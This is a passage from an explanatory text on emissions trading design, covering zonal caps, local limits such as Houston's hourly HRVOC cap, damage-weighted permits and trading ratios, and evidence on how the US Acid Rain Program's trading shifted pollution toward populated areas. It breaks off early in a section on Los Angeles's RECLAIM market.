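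Studies have estimated what zones could save if the regulator can find the right caps. In a study of sulfur dioxide in the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet, a single zone cost three to four times as much as a separate zone for each airshed (an area that shares the same air). Under a single cap, plants everywhere had to cut enough to clean up the worst places. A study of Baltimore found that zones also help within one city, but it would take at least three, and perhaps six, to halve the cost penalty.

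If the regulator has full information, smaller zones always lower the cost. If every plant had its own zone and the right cap, the region would reach least cost without any trading. With realistic information, smaller zones can raise the cost, because plants have fewer partners to trade with when the regulator sets the wrong caps. Atkinson and Tietenberg compared a system of six small zones in St. Louis, most of them squares 16 kilometers across, with two systems of three larger zones each. The six-zone system was the most expensive, and one of its zones contained only two plants.

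Firms may still get much of the saving from trading when a regulator has good reason to restrict it to a small area. According to Tietenberg, a study of American electric utilities estimated that letting each plant shift emission cuts among its own smokestacks and other discharge points would save 30 to 60 percent of the cost of complying with new sulfur rules. Trading with other utilities in the same state would reduce costs by another 20 percent, and trading between states by 15 percent more.

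More surprisingly, small zones did not reliably prevent hot spots in St. Louis. For five of the six standards that Atkinson and Tietenberg tried, at least one system with larger zones left cleaner air at the worst receptor than the small-zone system did. In their 1982 paper, they suggested that this happened because the caps didn't account for pollution blowing from one zone into another. In 1995, looking back at this study and another, Tietenberg mainly blamed differences in stack height.

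Two plants on the same street can have very different transfer coefficients if one has a short smokestack and the other a tall one. Suppose a ton from the short stack adds 0.8 units to the reading at a nearby receptor, and a ton from the tall stack adds 0.3. If the plant with the short stack buys permits for 10 tons from its neighbor, the reading rises by 5 units. Smaller zones would prevent this trade only if a boundary happened to run between the two plants. Tietenberg therefore recommends defining zones by stack height as well as location, with separate markets for tall and short stacks.

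By 1995, pure zonal systems were still rare, but some American rules restricted trades by direction. Under the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, a firm offsetting new ozone-forming emissions had to buy cuts from an area where the ozone problem was at least as severe as in its own area. In the same year, before the RECLAIM market began, Los Angeles divided its air basin into 38 zones and let firms sell credits only to buyers downwind. The commission responsible for ozone between Washington and Maine combined a rule about severity with one about wind. A cut in nitrogen oxides could offset new emissions only if the source making the cut had contributed to ozone violations in the place where the new emissions would occur. Trades could therefore cover long distances, but only along the path of the polluted air.

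### Local limits that permits cannot override

Regulatory tiering combines a tradable cap with a separate limit that polluters cannot exceed, however many permits they buy. In the American sulfur market, for example, a power plant could buy allowances from anywhere in the country but still had to obey the regulations that protected local air-quality standards. In the two-plant example, B could buy 25 permits from A but could not use them, because that would raise the city's reading from 50 to 65.

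The second limit has an advantage over zones because it affects only the sources that would break it. The others can trade in one large market at one price, and the regulator does not have to guess in advance how much each district should emit. Tietenberg prefers this approach to a rigid grid of zones. He reports that the EPA expected the local limits to block few sulfur trades, if any, because the required cuts were so large. But the limits made the program politically easier to adopt, since they assured people that their air would stay within the standard.

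This protection is limited to what the standards cover. Sulfur from a tall smokestack can pass over the local receptors and land on a forest or lake hundreds of miles away. In March 1993, New York State joined a lawsuit to make the EPA add a limit on the acid that falls on sensitive areas such as the Adirondacks. The limit would have restricted the use of purchased allowances upwind of those areas, even by plants that met every local standard.

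### Houston's hourly limit

Houston has used tiering to deal with the timing of pollution. Ozone forms there when volatile organic compounds react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight, and a few of these compounds react so fast that a sudden release can cause ozone to spike. *Controlling HRVOC Emissions*, a page by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, lists those the state regulates in Harris County, which includes most of Houston: ethylene, propylene, 1,3-butadiene and the butenes, all common in the petrochemical industry. Texas first adopted rules for them in 2002, after a study found that they played a significant role in the area's ozone.

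Since 2007, an annual cap has covered emissions of these compounds from flares, vents and cooling towers at industrial sites in the county. Each allowance lets a site emit one ton during the calendar year, and sites may trade allowances or save them for one more year. A site without enough allowances loses the shortfall, plus 10 percent, from its next allocation. *30 Tex. Admin. Code § 115.722* also limits each site to 1,200 pounds in any one hour, regardless of how many allowances it buys.

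Neither limit could replace the other. A site that emitted 1,200 pounds every hour would release 5,256 tons in a year, more than the original cap for the whole county. Without the hourly limit, a site with enough allowances could release many tons in one afternoon. Condition 2 fails here because the harm depends on more than the total.

Texas also has an unusual rule that if an accident pushes a site over the hourly limit of 1,200 pounds, the excess does not count toward the site's annual cap (EPA, *Approval and Promulgation of Air Quality Implementation Plans; Texas*, 2005). A site that releases 5,000 pounds in an hour therefore needs allowances for only 1,200 pounds, or 0.6 tons. The other 3,800 pounds break the hourly limit and can lead to penalties, but they require no allowances. State officials feared that otherwise a single accident could use up a small plant's allowances and force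 it to close for the rest of the year.

The EPA was uneasy about this because leaving out some emissions would weaken the incentive to prevent large releases or keep them small. It noted that in the Acid Rain Program, for example, sources had to account for all their emissions. It proposed approving the plan anyway. The hourly limit was about ten times the average rate at the largest sources, so the agency expected only exceptional releases to escape the annual cap. The EPA's *Approval and Promulgation of Air Quality Implementation Plans; Texas* (2006) made both limits part of the state's federally approved plan for ozone.

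The annual cap has turned out to be loose. According to TCEQ's *Highly Reactive Volatile Organic Compound Emission Cap and Trade (HECT) Program Audit* (2022), Texas lowered it by a quarter between 2014 and 2017, from 3,451.5 to 2,588.6 tons. But the 50 sites that reported for 2021 emitted only about 1,653 tons, leaving 45 percent of the cap unused. The average price of a current allowance, excluding free transfers, fell from 4,963 dollars in 2007 to 587 dollars in 2021. The right to an allowance every year was worth far more, about 185,000 dollars per annual ton in 2020. One reason may be that companies can also use allowances to meet part of the offset requirement for new or expanded plants.

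With so much of the cap unused, it's hard to credit trading with the whole fall in emissions since 2007. The audit also doesn't include how often sites broke the hourly limit, so it doesn't show whether the EPA was right to expect fewer large releases. The program is still running. TCEQ's *Trades Due by January 30, 2026* set a deadline for trades that sites needed to cover their 2025 emissions.

### Trading ratios based on distance

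Another way to account for location is to let firms trade across a whole region at a ratio other than one to one. The trading ratio is the number of units one source must give up for another to emit one more. In the two-plant example, to keep the city's reading steady, plant A must give up four tons for plant B to emit one more.

Some regulators have used distance as a stand-in for harm. Tietenberg gives the example of the San Francisco Bay Area, where a firm offsetting new emissions had to obtain 1.1 tons of cuts for each new ton if the source making the cuts was less than 2 miles away, 1.2 tons if it was 2 to 15 miles away, and 2.0 tons if it was farther.

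Distance is a poor guide to damage, because a plant 20 miles upwind of a city may affect its air more than a plant 3 miles downwind. The Bay Area ratios also treated trades in both directions alike, so a firm moving emissions from the city to empty land had to provide the same cuts as one moving them into the city. Every ratio was above one, so each trade lowered total emissions, but the higher ratios for distant trades discouraged them. Tietenberg describes the effect as a set of small trading zones and calls the policy misguided.

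Atkinson and Tietenberg proposed a trading ratio based on transfer coefficients. For each ton the seller gave up, the buyer could emit the seller's coefficient divided by the buyer's, both measured at the worst receptor, up to a limit of one ton. If B bought from A, it could emit 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter of a ton, for each ton A gave up. If A bought from B, the formula would give four tons, but the limit would reduce this to one. Total emissions therefore could not rise, and the air at the worst receptor could not get worse. The regulator would have to check which receptor would be worst after the trade, but would not need a separate market for each receptor.

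Ratios can also apply to different chemicals at the same site. Houston's program for highly reactive volatile organic compounds at first let companies convert credits for cutting other volatile organic compounds into allowances, based on an estimate of how much ozone a gram of each could form. According to the 2022 audit, companies exchanged 22.5 tons a year of these credits for 1.7 tons of allowances, a ratio of about thirteen to one. Texas has since repealed the provision.

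Like zone caps, location-based ratios can go out of date as industries grow, move and close. If the regulator keeps updating the ratios, firms can't be sure what their permits will be worth, but if it doesn't, firms may be trading at rates that no longer reflect the harm their emissions do.

### Nitrogen in Long Island Sound

Connecticut has avoided much of this difficulty in a market for sewage plants, which rarely move. Nitrogen from the plants feeds algae in Long Island Sound, and when the algae decay, they use up the oxygen in the water. The problem is worst in the western part of the Sound, and a pound of nitrogen released farther away generally does less harm there.

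In 2002 the state set up an exchange for 78 municipal treatment plants. Plants that remove more nitrogen than required earn credits, and those that remove too little must buy them. The state runs the exchange as a clearinghouse, so a town doesn't have to find its own trading partner.

Each plant has an equivalency factor. Counsel Stack's *Connecticut § 22a-521* defines it as the change in the Sound's dissolved oxygen per unit of nitrogen from that plant's location, divided by the change per unit from the location with the greatest effect. Multiplying a plant's pounds of nitrogen by its factor gives its equivalent pounds. For example, if a western plant with a factor of 1.0 exceeds its limit by 100 pounds, an eastern plant with a factor of 0.2 would have to remove 500 extra pounds to make up for it. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, the state's environment commissioner may revise the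 factors but must first allow at least 30 days for public comment.

The factors work much like the transfer coefficients for ambient permits, but the market is simpler because it protects one large problem area instead of many receptors. Each plant therefore has one factor and needs one kind of credit. Connecticut also has a second tier, which bars a plant from trading if the trade would harm the water near its own outlet.

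*Nitrogen Control Program for Long Island Sound*, from Connecticut's Department of Energy and Environmental Protection, reports that the state's nitrogen load had fallen by nearly 65 percent by 2014. This does not show how much trading contributed, since towns were also under legal pressure to upgrade their plants. According to the Long Island Sound Partnership's *Nitrogen Loading*, plants in Connecticut and New York together released 20,614 equivalent pounds of nitrogen a day in 2024, down from a baseline of 59,000 and below the official target.

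The exchange's success has also reduced demand for trading. The *LISS Nutrient Trading Summary Report* (2021), by NEIWPCC, an interstate water commission in New England, credits the exchange with helping plants go beyond their required cuts. But the report found too little demand to support a wider market, because most plants and other direct dischargers around the Sound were by then well within their limits.

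Virginia runs a similar system for nutrients in its rivers, using "delivery factors" to set the share of a plant's discharge that counts. The state Department of Environmental Quality's *2024 Nutrient Credit Transfers* (2025) lists a plant in the James River basin that exceeded its nitrogen allocation by 415 pounds. Its delivery factor was 0.64, so it needed credits for only 266 pounds.

### Weighting permits by damage

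Damage-weighted permits require a source to hold more permits per ton the more harm its emissions do. They therefore account for how many people breathe the air, which concentration limits and the ratios that help to meet them do not. To set the weights, a regulator has to estimate the monetary value of each source's marginal damage.

Economists once regarded damage-weighted trading as impractical, but better models have made it possible to attempt for a whole country. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, used a model that links emissions to air quality, exposure and damage to estimate the harm from one more ton at each of thousands of American sources. They proposed letting firms trade at the ratio of these marginal damages.

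Suppose each ton from A does 45 dollars of damage and each ton from B does 180. The best outcome is for each plant to cut until its marginal abatement cost equals the damage from its next ton. A then cuts 45 tons and emits 55, while B cuts 60 and emits 40. The regulator can achieve this by issuing 215 permits and requiring one per ton from A and four per ton from B. Abatement costs 6,412.50 dollars and the remaining pollution does 9,675 dollars of damage, for a total of about 16,088 dollars.

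The best one-for-one cap for these plants also allows 95 tons, but A would emit 21.25 of them and B 73.75. Abatement would cost less, about 4,134 dollars, but damage would be 14,231 dollars, for a total of about 18,366. Weighting the permits therefore saves about 2,278 dollars with the same total emissions.

This calculation favors cutting pollution where many people live, because a ton does more total harm there. Tietenberg notes that this conflicts with a popular view that everyone should face the same risk wherever they live or work. A family in a small town next to a power plant may breathe worse air than anyone in the city, yet the plant could have a low damage weight because few people live nearby. To protect that family, a regulator would still need a local limit.

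### When damage ratios are not the best ratios

Damage-weighted permits can do worse than one-for-one permits even if the damage estimates are perfect, because a regulator has to set the cap before it knows what abatement will cost. Fowlie and Muller (2019) examined this problem in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, using a market in nitrogen oxides from power plants and other large sources in the eastern United States.

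Suppose the regulator has issued the 215 weighted permits, and B's abatement then turns out to cost twice as much as expected. B should ideally cut 30 tons, because its thirtieth ton of abatement now costs 180 dollars, as much as the damage it prevents. But the weighted cap fixes total damage at 9,675 dollars whatever abatement costs, so B has to cut about 52 tons, and A cuts about 78 tons instead of the ideal 45. Abatement and damage together cost about 20,751 dollars.

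With the one-for-one cap, B would buy more permits from A and cut only 15 tons. That is too little, but the combined cost would be 20,475 dollars, slightly less than with weighted permits. The one-for-one cap does better here because it lets damage rise when preventing it becomes unusually expensive.

Weighted permits do better when the error runs the other way. If B's abatement cost half as much as expected, the total would be about 13,156 dollars with weighted permits and 15,413 with one-for-one permits. So the possibility of error alone is not a reason to give up on weighting. Whether weighting is better depends on which costs are uncertain, how large the errors could be, and how the expensive plants compare with the harmful ones.

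A regulator could also keep weighted trading but change the weights. Holland and Yates (2015) show in *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets* that trading at the ratio of marginal damages is best if the regulator knows the firms' costs, but generally not if the firms know more about their costs than the regulator does.

In the two-plant example, suppose the regulator thinks B's costs are equally likely to be double or half the original estimate, and chooses the best cap for each trading ratio. One-for-one trading would then produce an average net benefit of 4,574 dollars compared with no regulation. A ratio of four to one, which matches the damages, would raise this to 5,649 dollars. But a ratio of about 2.7 to one would do slightly better, at 5,773 dollars.

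Trades between A and B at a four-to-one ratio leave total damage unchanged. A lower ratio makes A's permits cheaper for B, but each purchase then increases total damage. B buys more permits when its abatement is expensive, which is when it makes sense to accept more damage. The lower ratio therefore lets total damage adjust somewhat to B's abatement costs, which a fixed limit on damage would prevent.

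In this example, most of the benefit comes from abandoning one-for-one trading, and getting the ratio exactly right adds little. The exact ratio can matter more in other markets. Holland and Yates calculated the best ratios for a global carbon market and a regional nitrogen market, and found the gain over damage ratios ranged from trivial to substantial. The damage ratio for carbon dioxide is one to one, so their result means that even for a uniformly mixed pollutant, one-for-one trading may not be the best policy when abatement costs are uncertain.

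## What trading did in the US Acid Rain Program

The Acid Rain Program let American power plants trade sulfur dioxide allowances one for one nationwide, although a ton did more harm in some places than in others. Emissions fell steeply after the program took effect in 1995, and early studies found no hot spots. Later studies found that trading had moved emissions toward places where more people lived, so the remaining pollution did more harm than the same tonnage would have done without trading. This doesn't contradict the early studies, which made a different comparison.

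### The 1990 law and its two phases

Sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants forms sulfuric acid in the atmosphere, which falls as acid rain. By the late 1980s, many people feared that acid rain was damaging lakes, forests and buildings in the northeastern United States and southeastern Canada. Congress responded with Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which aimed to cut the country's annual sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) gives 1980 emissions as about 25.9 million tons, of which about 17.5 million came from power plants.

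The program started with the dirtiest plants. From 1995 to 1999 it covered 263 generating units, almost all east of the Mississippi River, plus some whose owners chose to join early. In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units, covering nearly all fossil-fuel plants in the continental United States. The annual cap was then 9.2 million tons and was due to fall in 2010 to 8.95 million, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

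The government gave the allowances away, based on how much fuel each unit had burned in 1985–87. In the second phase, a unit received enough to emit 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat). A unit that had used 20 trillion Btu a year would get 12,000 allowances, whether it was near a city or in a desert.

Owners could sell spare allowances anywhere in the country or bank them, but they could not borrow from future years. They had to monitor their emissions continuously. For each ton not covered by an allowance, an owner paid a fine of 2,000 dollars and lost one allowance from the next year's allocation. An allowance usually cost between 100 and 200 dollars at the time. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that compliance was nearly 100 percent.

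### Why Congress did not restrict trades by location

Congress considered requiring the EPA to divide the country into trading zones but dropped the idea. *From Obstacle to Opportunity* (Aulisi, Dudek and colleagues, 2000) explains why. It is a supporter's account, written for Environmental Defense, a campaign group that had promoted the trading plan.

Winds spread emissions from the Midwest and South over much of the eastern United States. The damage to a lake depends mainly on how much acid builds up in it over the years, and Congress concluded that total emissions mattered more than any one plant's contribution. It expected the required cut in emissions to far outweigh any effect of trading on where they occurred.

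Supporters also expected trading to reduce pollution where much of the acid came from. In 1989 Daniel Dudek, an economist at the group, argued that the biggest emitters in the Midwest and parts of the South, which were upwind of the Northeast, could make large cuts at a low cost per ton. They would therefore cut more than the law required and sell or bank the difference.

The local limits on sulfur dioxide stayed in force, but they did little for distant lakes and had helped to cause acid rain. Schmalensee and Stavins describe how utilities met the air-quality standards of the 1970s by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, many over 500 feet high, which sent the gas far downwind.

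People in the Northeast feared that their own utilities would cut their emissions and sell allowances to plants in the Midwest and Southeast, whose emissions would then blow over New York and the rest of the Northeast. New York joined a lawsuit over this danger in 1993. The national cap could not rule it out, so supporters of the program were relying on a prediction about which plants would buy allowances.

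### The search for hot spots

In its first years, the program seemed to prove the supporters right. Aulisi and colleagues examined allowance flows into and out of 11 midwestern states from 1995 to 1998. Plants there brought in allowances for 2.68 million tons, a fifth of them from the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic, and sent out allowances for 2.12 million. The net inflow of 560,000 tons was only 3.4 percent of the plants' original allocation from the government. The plants emitted 13.9 million tons over the four years, 15 percent less than that allocation allowed, and banked much of the rest.

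Over the whole first phase, plants in 22 of the 24 participating states emitted less than their basic allocation. Some of the largest extra cuts came from high-emission states such as Ohio and Indiana. Byron Swift of the Environmental Law Institute, whom Aulisi and colleagues quote, found that net trades between regions accounted for only 3 percent of the allowances used, and that many of the largest emitters had made the largest cuts. He concluded that trading had lowered pollution in potential hot spots.

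Environmental measurements also showed improvement. Mary Nichols, then in charge of air pollution at the EPA, told Congress in 1997 that the amount of sulfur falling in rain and snow had dropped by 10 to 25 percent over large areas of the East in 1995. In the Adirondacks, sulfate levels fell in 92 percent of a representative sample of lakes between 1992 and 1999, although many sensitive ecosystems had yet to recover. In 2012, Schmalensee and Stavins also concluded that the program had not created significant hot spots, in the strict sense of places with unacceptably high concentrations.

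This is good evidence that the outcome New York feared did not happen in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about the effect of trading itself, because the measurements compare the air before and after the program began, not with and without trading. The studies of allowance flows counted tons without weighting them by how many people lived downwind. Regional totals can also hide large shifts between states. Burtraw and Mansur (1999), in *The Effects of Trading and Banking in the SO2 Allowance Market*, attributed a shift of more than 20 percent of emissions in some states to trading, banking or both.

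The early studies also ended too soon. Few western plants were in the program before 2000, so allowances had little chance to move from west to east. By the end of 1999, power companies had also banked 11.6 million unused allowances, more than a full year's cap, which they could use later anywhere.

### Why emissions moved toward cities

Congress designed the program to protect lakes and forests, but its main benefit was to human health. Some sulfur dioxide turns into fine sulfate particles that people breathe, and during the 1990s researchers found much stronger evidence of how harmful these particles are. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates of the program's benefits ranging from $59 billion to $116 billion a year, with more than 95 percent coming from better health. Ignoring the location of emissions is much harder to justify for this kind of harm, because the harm depends on how many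 people live downwind.

The price of coal largely determined which plants bought allowances. The cheapest low-sulfur coal came from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana. After Congress deregulated the railroads, the average cost of shipping it to midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Hauling it farther east was still expensive, and plants there had high-sulfur Appalachian coal nearby. Many boilers also needed modifications to burn the western coal efficiently.

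*The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimated these costs for American power plants in 2002. Its figures can be used to work out roughly what an average plant in each region would have paid to switch from high-sulfur northern Appalachian coal to Powder River Basin coal. Prices below are in 1995 cents per million Btu.

| | West | Midwest | South | Northeast |
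|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder River coal, delivered | 86 | 97 | 129 | 135 |
| High-sulfur Appalachian coal, delivered | 149 | 116 | 118 | 112 |
| Cost of switching, including 48 cents for boiler changes | −15 | 29 | 59 | 71 |

Switching to low-sulfur coal would lower a plant's emissions by about 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. At 160 dollars a ton, allowances for those 5 pounds cost about 40 cents. An average plant in the Northeast would save 31 cents per million Btu by buying allowances instead of switching. An average plant in the West would burn low-sulfur coal even if allowances were free. These are rough averages, and conditions varied widely within each region, especially the Midwest, which stretches from Ohio to the Great Plains.

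Many sellers had allowances to spare without doing anything new. Federal rules already required power plants built since the early 1970s to be fairly clean, but these plants received allowances too. In 2002 the 237 coal-fired units under those rules received about 2.7 million allowances and emitted 2.3 million tons. Chan and colleagues found that sellers were more likely to be in sparsely populated areas west of the Mississippi, while buyers were older coal-fired units in the Midwest and East.

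So the plants that did the most harm per ton also tended to face the highest abatement costs, as plant B did in the earlier examples. One-for-one trading therefore tended to move emissions toward places where more people lived. If the cheap low-sulfur coal had been in Pennsylvania, trading might well have moved emissions the other way and reduced the harm.

### How much damage trading added

To estimate this harm, researchers have to assume what would have happened without trading. They can assume that each plant would have emitted only as much as its original allocation allowed, or that the government would have set a uniform performance standard, which limits every plant to the same emissions per unit of heat. Studies have used both assumptions and produced the following estimates, in billions of dollars a year.

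| Estimate | Added damage compared with the initial allocation | Added damage compared with a uniform standard |
|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues, 2000–2007, conservative value for mortality risk | 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Henry and colleagues, 2000–2007, EPA value | 2.4 to 3.2 | 4.4 to 5.4 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2002 | 2.1 | −0.17 |

Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011) found in *The social cost of trading* that trading raised damage in both comparisons. Their estimates roughly triple when they use the EPA's value for the risk of death instead of a more conservative one. They doubted that the program was more efficient than comparable regulation without trading, and recommended weighting each ton by its marginal damage.

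Chan and colleagues modelled where the pollution from each plant went in 2002, how many people breathed it, and how many died as a result. Their comparison with the initial allocation covered every unit in the program. They assumed that without trading, each unit would have emitted the amount allowed by its own 2002 allowances plus any banked allowances it actually used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons with or without trading, so any difference in damage came from where the emissions occurred.

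In the model, these emissions caused about 21,000 deaths with trading, 386 more than without it. With each death valued at 6 million dollars in 2000 prices, and smaller effects on illness included, trading increased the damage by 2.1 billion dollars in 1995 prices, or 1.8 percent. The estimated increase falls to 750 million dollars if each death is valued at 2 million dollars, and rises to 3.4 billion if fine particles are as deadly as a later review of the evidence suggested. Trading increased the damage under every assumption tested.

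The comparison may even understate the effect of trading, because it assumes that without trading, plants would have used their full allocations. In southern California, for instance, state rules would probably have kept emissions below those allocations anyway, so the model credits trading with reductions that would have happened without it.

In most counties where trading increased the damage, the increase was 1 to 5 percent. It was 5 to 10 percent in most of Maryland, northern Virginia, and central and eastern Pennsylvania, and more than 10 percent in a few counties in West Virginia. The largest increases in dollars were around Pittsburgh, Washington and Baltimore. Trading reduced the damage in coastal counties north of New York City. The added health damage that these studies found fell most heavily on cities south of New York, which had worried about acid from the Midwest reaching its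 lakes.

### Why the uniform standard gives a different answer

Chan and colleagues' other comparison covers only 761 older coal-fired units, which emitted about 7.1 million tons a year. They calculated that a uniform standard of about 2.06 pounds per million Btu would have produced the same total. Under that standard, 204 units would have had to cut emissions, but cleaner units could have emitted more, within state and local rules. Damage would have been lower in the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic but higher in parts of the Midwest and South. Total damage would have been 170 million dollars (0.18 percent) higher than with trading, with about 25 more deaths.

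This is consistent with the 2.1 billion dollar figure. In 2002 the 761 units emitted about 2 million tons more than their allowances for that year, and they covered two-thirds of the excess with allowances bought from other units. The uniform standard in this comparison lets them keep emitting those tons. The comparison therefore tests how trading rearranged pollution among the older plants, but leaves out the extra pollution they emitted using allowances from newer plants and plants that did not burn coal.

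That may also explain part of the disagreement with Henry and colleagues, who found that trading added billions of dollars of damage relative to a uniform standard. If their standard covered sellers as well as buyers, it would have captured allowances moving between the two groups. The studies also cover different years. Their results are much closer when trading is compared with the initial allocation, and that comparison better shows how trading changed the location of harm.

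The saving in abatement costs is less certain than is often assumed. Chan and colleagues estimated that the 761 units saved between 186 and 200 million dollars in 2002 compared with the uniform standard, about a fifth of their compliance costs. In a 2015 draft, *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues had put the saving at 210 to 240 million dollars, and NBER's *The Cap-and-Trade Sulfur Dioxide Allowances Market Experiment* (2016) gave about 250 million.

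Earlier forecasts for the second phase had ranged from 784 million to 1.92 billion dollars a year. One reason for the lower result is that banked allowances made the limit on emissions looser in 2002 than it would eventually have become. Another is that companies installed scrubbers at fourteen of the units after 1995, at a cost of 247 to 1,702 dollars per ton removed, when they could have bought allowances for about 160 dollars. This added 88 million dollars to the cost of compliance in 2002. The estimate also leaves out the value of postponing cuts by banking, so Chan and colleagues regard it as a lower bound.

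Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the 200 million dollars saved from the 2.1 billion dollars of added damage and concluding that trading did far more harm than good, because the figures cover different groups of plants and are measured against different alternatives. If the 761 units had been unable to buy allowances, they would have had to cut roughly another 1.3 million tons, and the 200 million dollars doesn't include the cost of those cuts.

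Henry and colleagues cite program-wide savings of 0.7 to 2.1 billion dollars a year. At the EPA's value for mortality risk, the added damage exceeds even the highest savings estimate. At the conservative value, the ranges of damage and savings overlap. On this evidence, whether trading was worthwhile depends on the value given to mortality risk and on which savings estimate is right.

### Cleaner air, but less of an improvement

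Although trading added to the damage, the air became much cleaner. Annual emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004. In the Mid-Atlantic, where trading later did some of its greatest harm, plants in the first phase had already cut emissions by 43 percent between 1990 and 1999. So a county near Baltimore where trading raised the damage by 5 to 10 percent could have had much cleaner air than before the program.

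By a rough calculation, trading made the improvement about 3 percent smaller than the same total cut in emissions could have achieved. Chan and colleagues estimate total damage in 2002 at about 120 billion dollars. Divided by 10.2 million tons, that is an average of about 11,750 dollars per ton. At that rate, the damage that trading added was equivalent to emitting about 180,000 more tons. Emissions had fallen by 5.7 million tons since 1990, about 30 times as much.

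Schmalensee and Stavins report that about a third of the reduction in emissions in the program's early years came from railroad deregulation, which had made low-sulfur coal cheaper before the program began. This doesn't affect the comparison between trading and no trading, since both start from the same total.

The early studies found no hot spots in the strict sense. Later studies found many places that were dirtier than they would have been without trading, which are hot spots in a looser sense. Local limits on sulfur dioxide could not prevent these hot spots, because much of the harm came from particles that formed farther downwind.

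### Would the cap have been looser without trading?

Comparing trading with an equal cut made without trading assumes that Congress would have required that cut anyway. Supporters of the program dispute this. According to Aulisi and colleagues, economists in the George H. W. Bush administration initially favored a cut of only 8 million tons, the same amount as in earlier congressional bills. The administration then proposed 10 million because it expected trading to save money. Aulisi and colleagues also credit trading with making a firm cap on total emissions politically possible after years of failed attempts.

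If this is right, the benefit easily outweighs the damage from moving emissions around. At 11,750 dollars a ton, an extra cut of 2 million tons would be worth about 23 billion dollars a year. Trading would need to have secured only about 180,000 of those tons, or 9 percent, to offset the 2.1 billion dollars in damage.

Trading may not account for the full 2 million. Environmental Defense had campaigned for the program and had an interest in its reputation. Schmalensee and Stavins give other reasons for the target, including the president's wish to keep a campaign promise and win over environmental groups. But they also say that officials looked for the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive. Trading lowered the expected cost of cuts, so it could have moved that point toward a tighter cap. Trading probably made the cap at least somewhat tighter, though nobody can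 say by how much.

Even so, this argument only supports trading over no trading, and doesn't show that the trades had to be one for one. Damage-weighted permits would also have let plants look for cheap cuts, and could have avoided much of the shift toward cities. It is harder to say whether Congress would have passed such a program in 1990, when the science of fine particles was less developed and the owners of plants near cities would have needed more allowances for every ton.

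### North Carolina v. EPA and the end of nationwide trading

Once the health effects of fine particles became clear, the cap looked far too loose, but Title IV did not let the EPA tighten it. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a lower cap in 2002, and the bill died in committee in 2005. That May, the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which relied on a different part of the Clean Air Act. The rule aimed to cut sulfur dioxide emissions to 70 percent below their 2003 level, partly by making plants in the affected eastern states surrender extra allowances for each ton they emitted.

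Allowance prices had been fairly stable for a decade. They rose from $273 at the EPA's 2004 auction to $703 at the 2005 auction in anticipation of the tighter rule, and passed $1,200 later that year. Supply disruptions in natural gas and low-sulfur coal contributed to the rise. Prices then fell just as quickly, as doubts grew about whether the rule would survive.

North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued the EPA in 2006. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that interfere with another state's efforts to meet air-quality standards. The states argued that under the new rule, a plant upwind of North Carolina could comply by buying allowances from a plant elsewhere, which would not improve North Carolina's air.

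On July 11, 2008, in *North Carolina v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule. It held that the EPA could not ignore the relationship between the sources of pollution and the places that received it. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. In December the court let the rule stay in force until the EPA replaced it, but the replacement could not allow unlimited trading between states under this part of the law.

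The EPA finalized its replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in 2011. The rule gave each state an emissions budget, divided the states into two groups, and allowed only limited trading across state lines. This works much like a zonal permit system. Plants in Pennsylvania could no longer cover large increases by buying allowances from Wyoming, but emissions could still move toward a city within the same state. The budgets also ruled out many trades that would have saved money, which is why Schmalensee and Stavins describe the change as the end of the national market.

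The original program remained in force, but the newer state and federal limits left plants with little reason to buy its allowances. At the EPA's 2012 auction, an allowance to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide sold for 56 cents.

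## What trading did in Los Angeles under RECLAIM

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) began in 1994 and let refineries, factories and power plants in the Los Angeles basin trade the right to emit nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides. It covered a much smaller area than the sulfur dioxide market, in which power plants traded across the continent. Participating facilities cut their nitrogen oxide emissions more than similar California facilities outside the program did, and on average every racial and income group seems to have benefited. Researchers disagree about which groups benefited most, largely because they measure exposure in different ways.

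### How the market worked

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns at high temperatures, and they help produce both fine particles and ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Los Angeles had some of the worst ozone in the United States, and in 1989 its regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, introduced strict rules for industrial plants. Companies fought them as too expensive. In 1990 Congress required areas with extreme ozone problems, which meant Los Angeles, to use economic incentives. The district then replaced more than 40 of its rules with RECLAIM, on the understanding that the market would cut emissions at least as much as those rules would have.

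*What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) reports that RECLAIM started with 392 facilities, including almost every private plant in the district that emitted at least four tons a year of nitrogen oxides or sulfur oxides. Nearly three quarters were manufacturers. All the facilities together produced over 65 percent of the nitrogen oxides from the region's stationary sources. But an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put RECLAIM's share at only 17 percent of all nitrogen oxides in the basin and 31 percent of all sulfur oxides, so even a perfect market would have left most of the basin's nitrogen oxides untouched.

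Each permit, called a RECLAIM trading credit, let a plant emit one pound during a particular twelve-month period. The district gave the credits away according to each plant's past fuel use and equipment, and told every plant at the start how many it would receive each year until 2010. The total number of credits for nitrogen oxides fell by more than 70 percent over the first ten years. By the end of 2003 it had reached the level the old rules were supposed to achieve by 2010.

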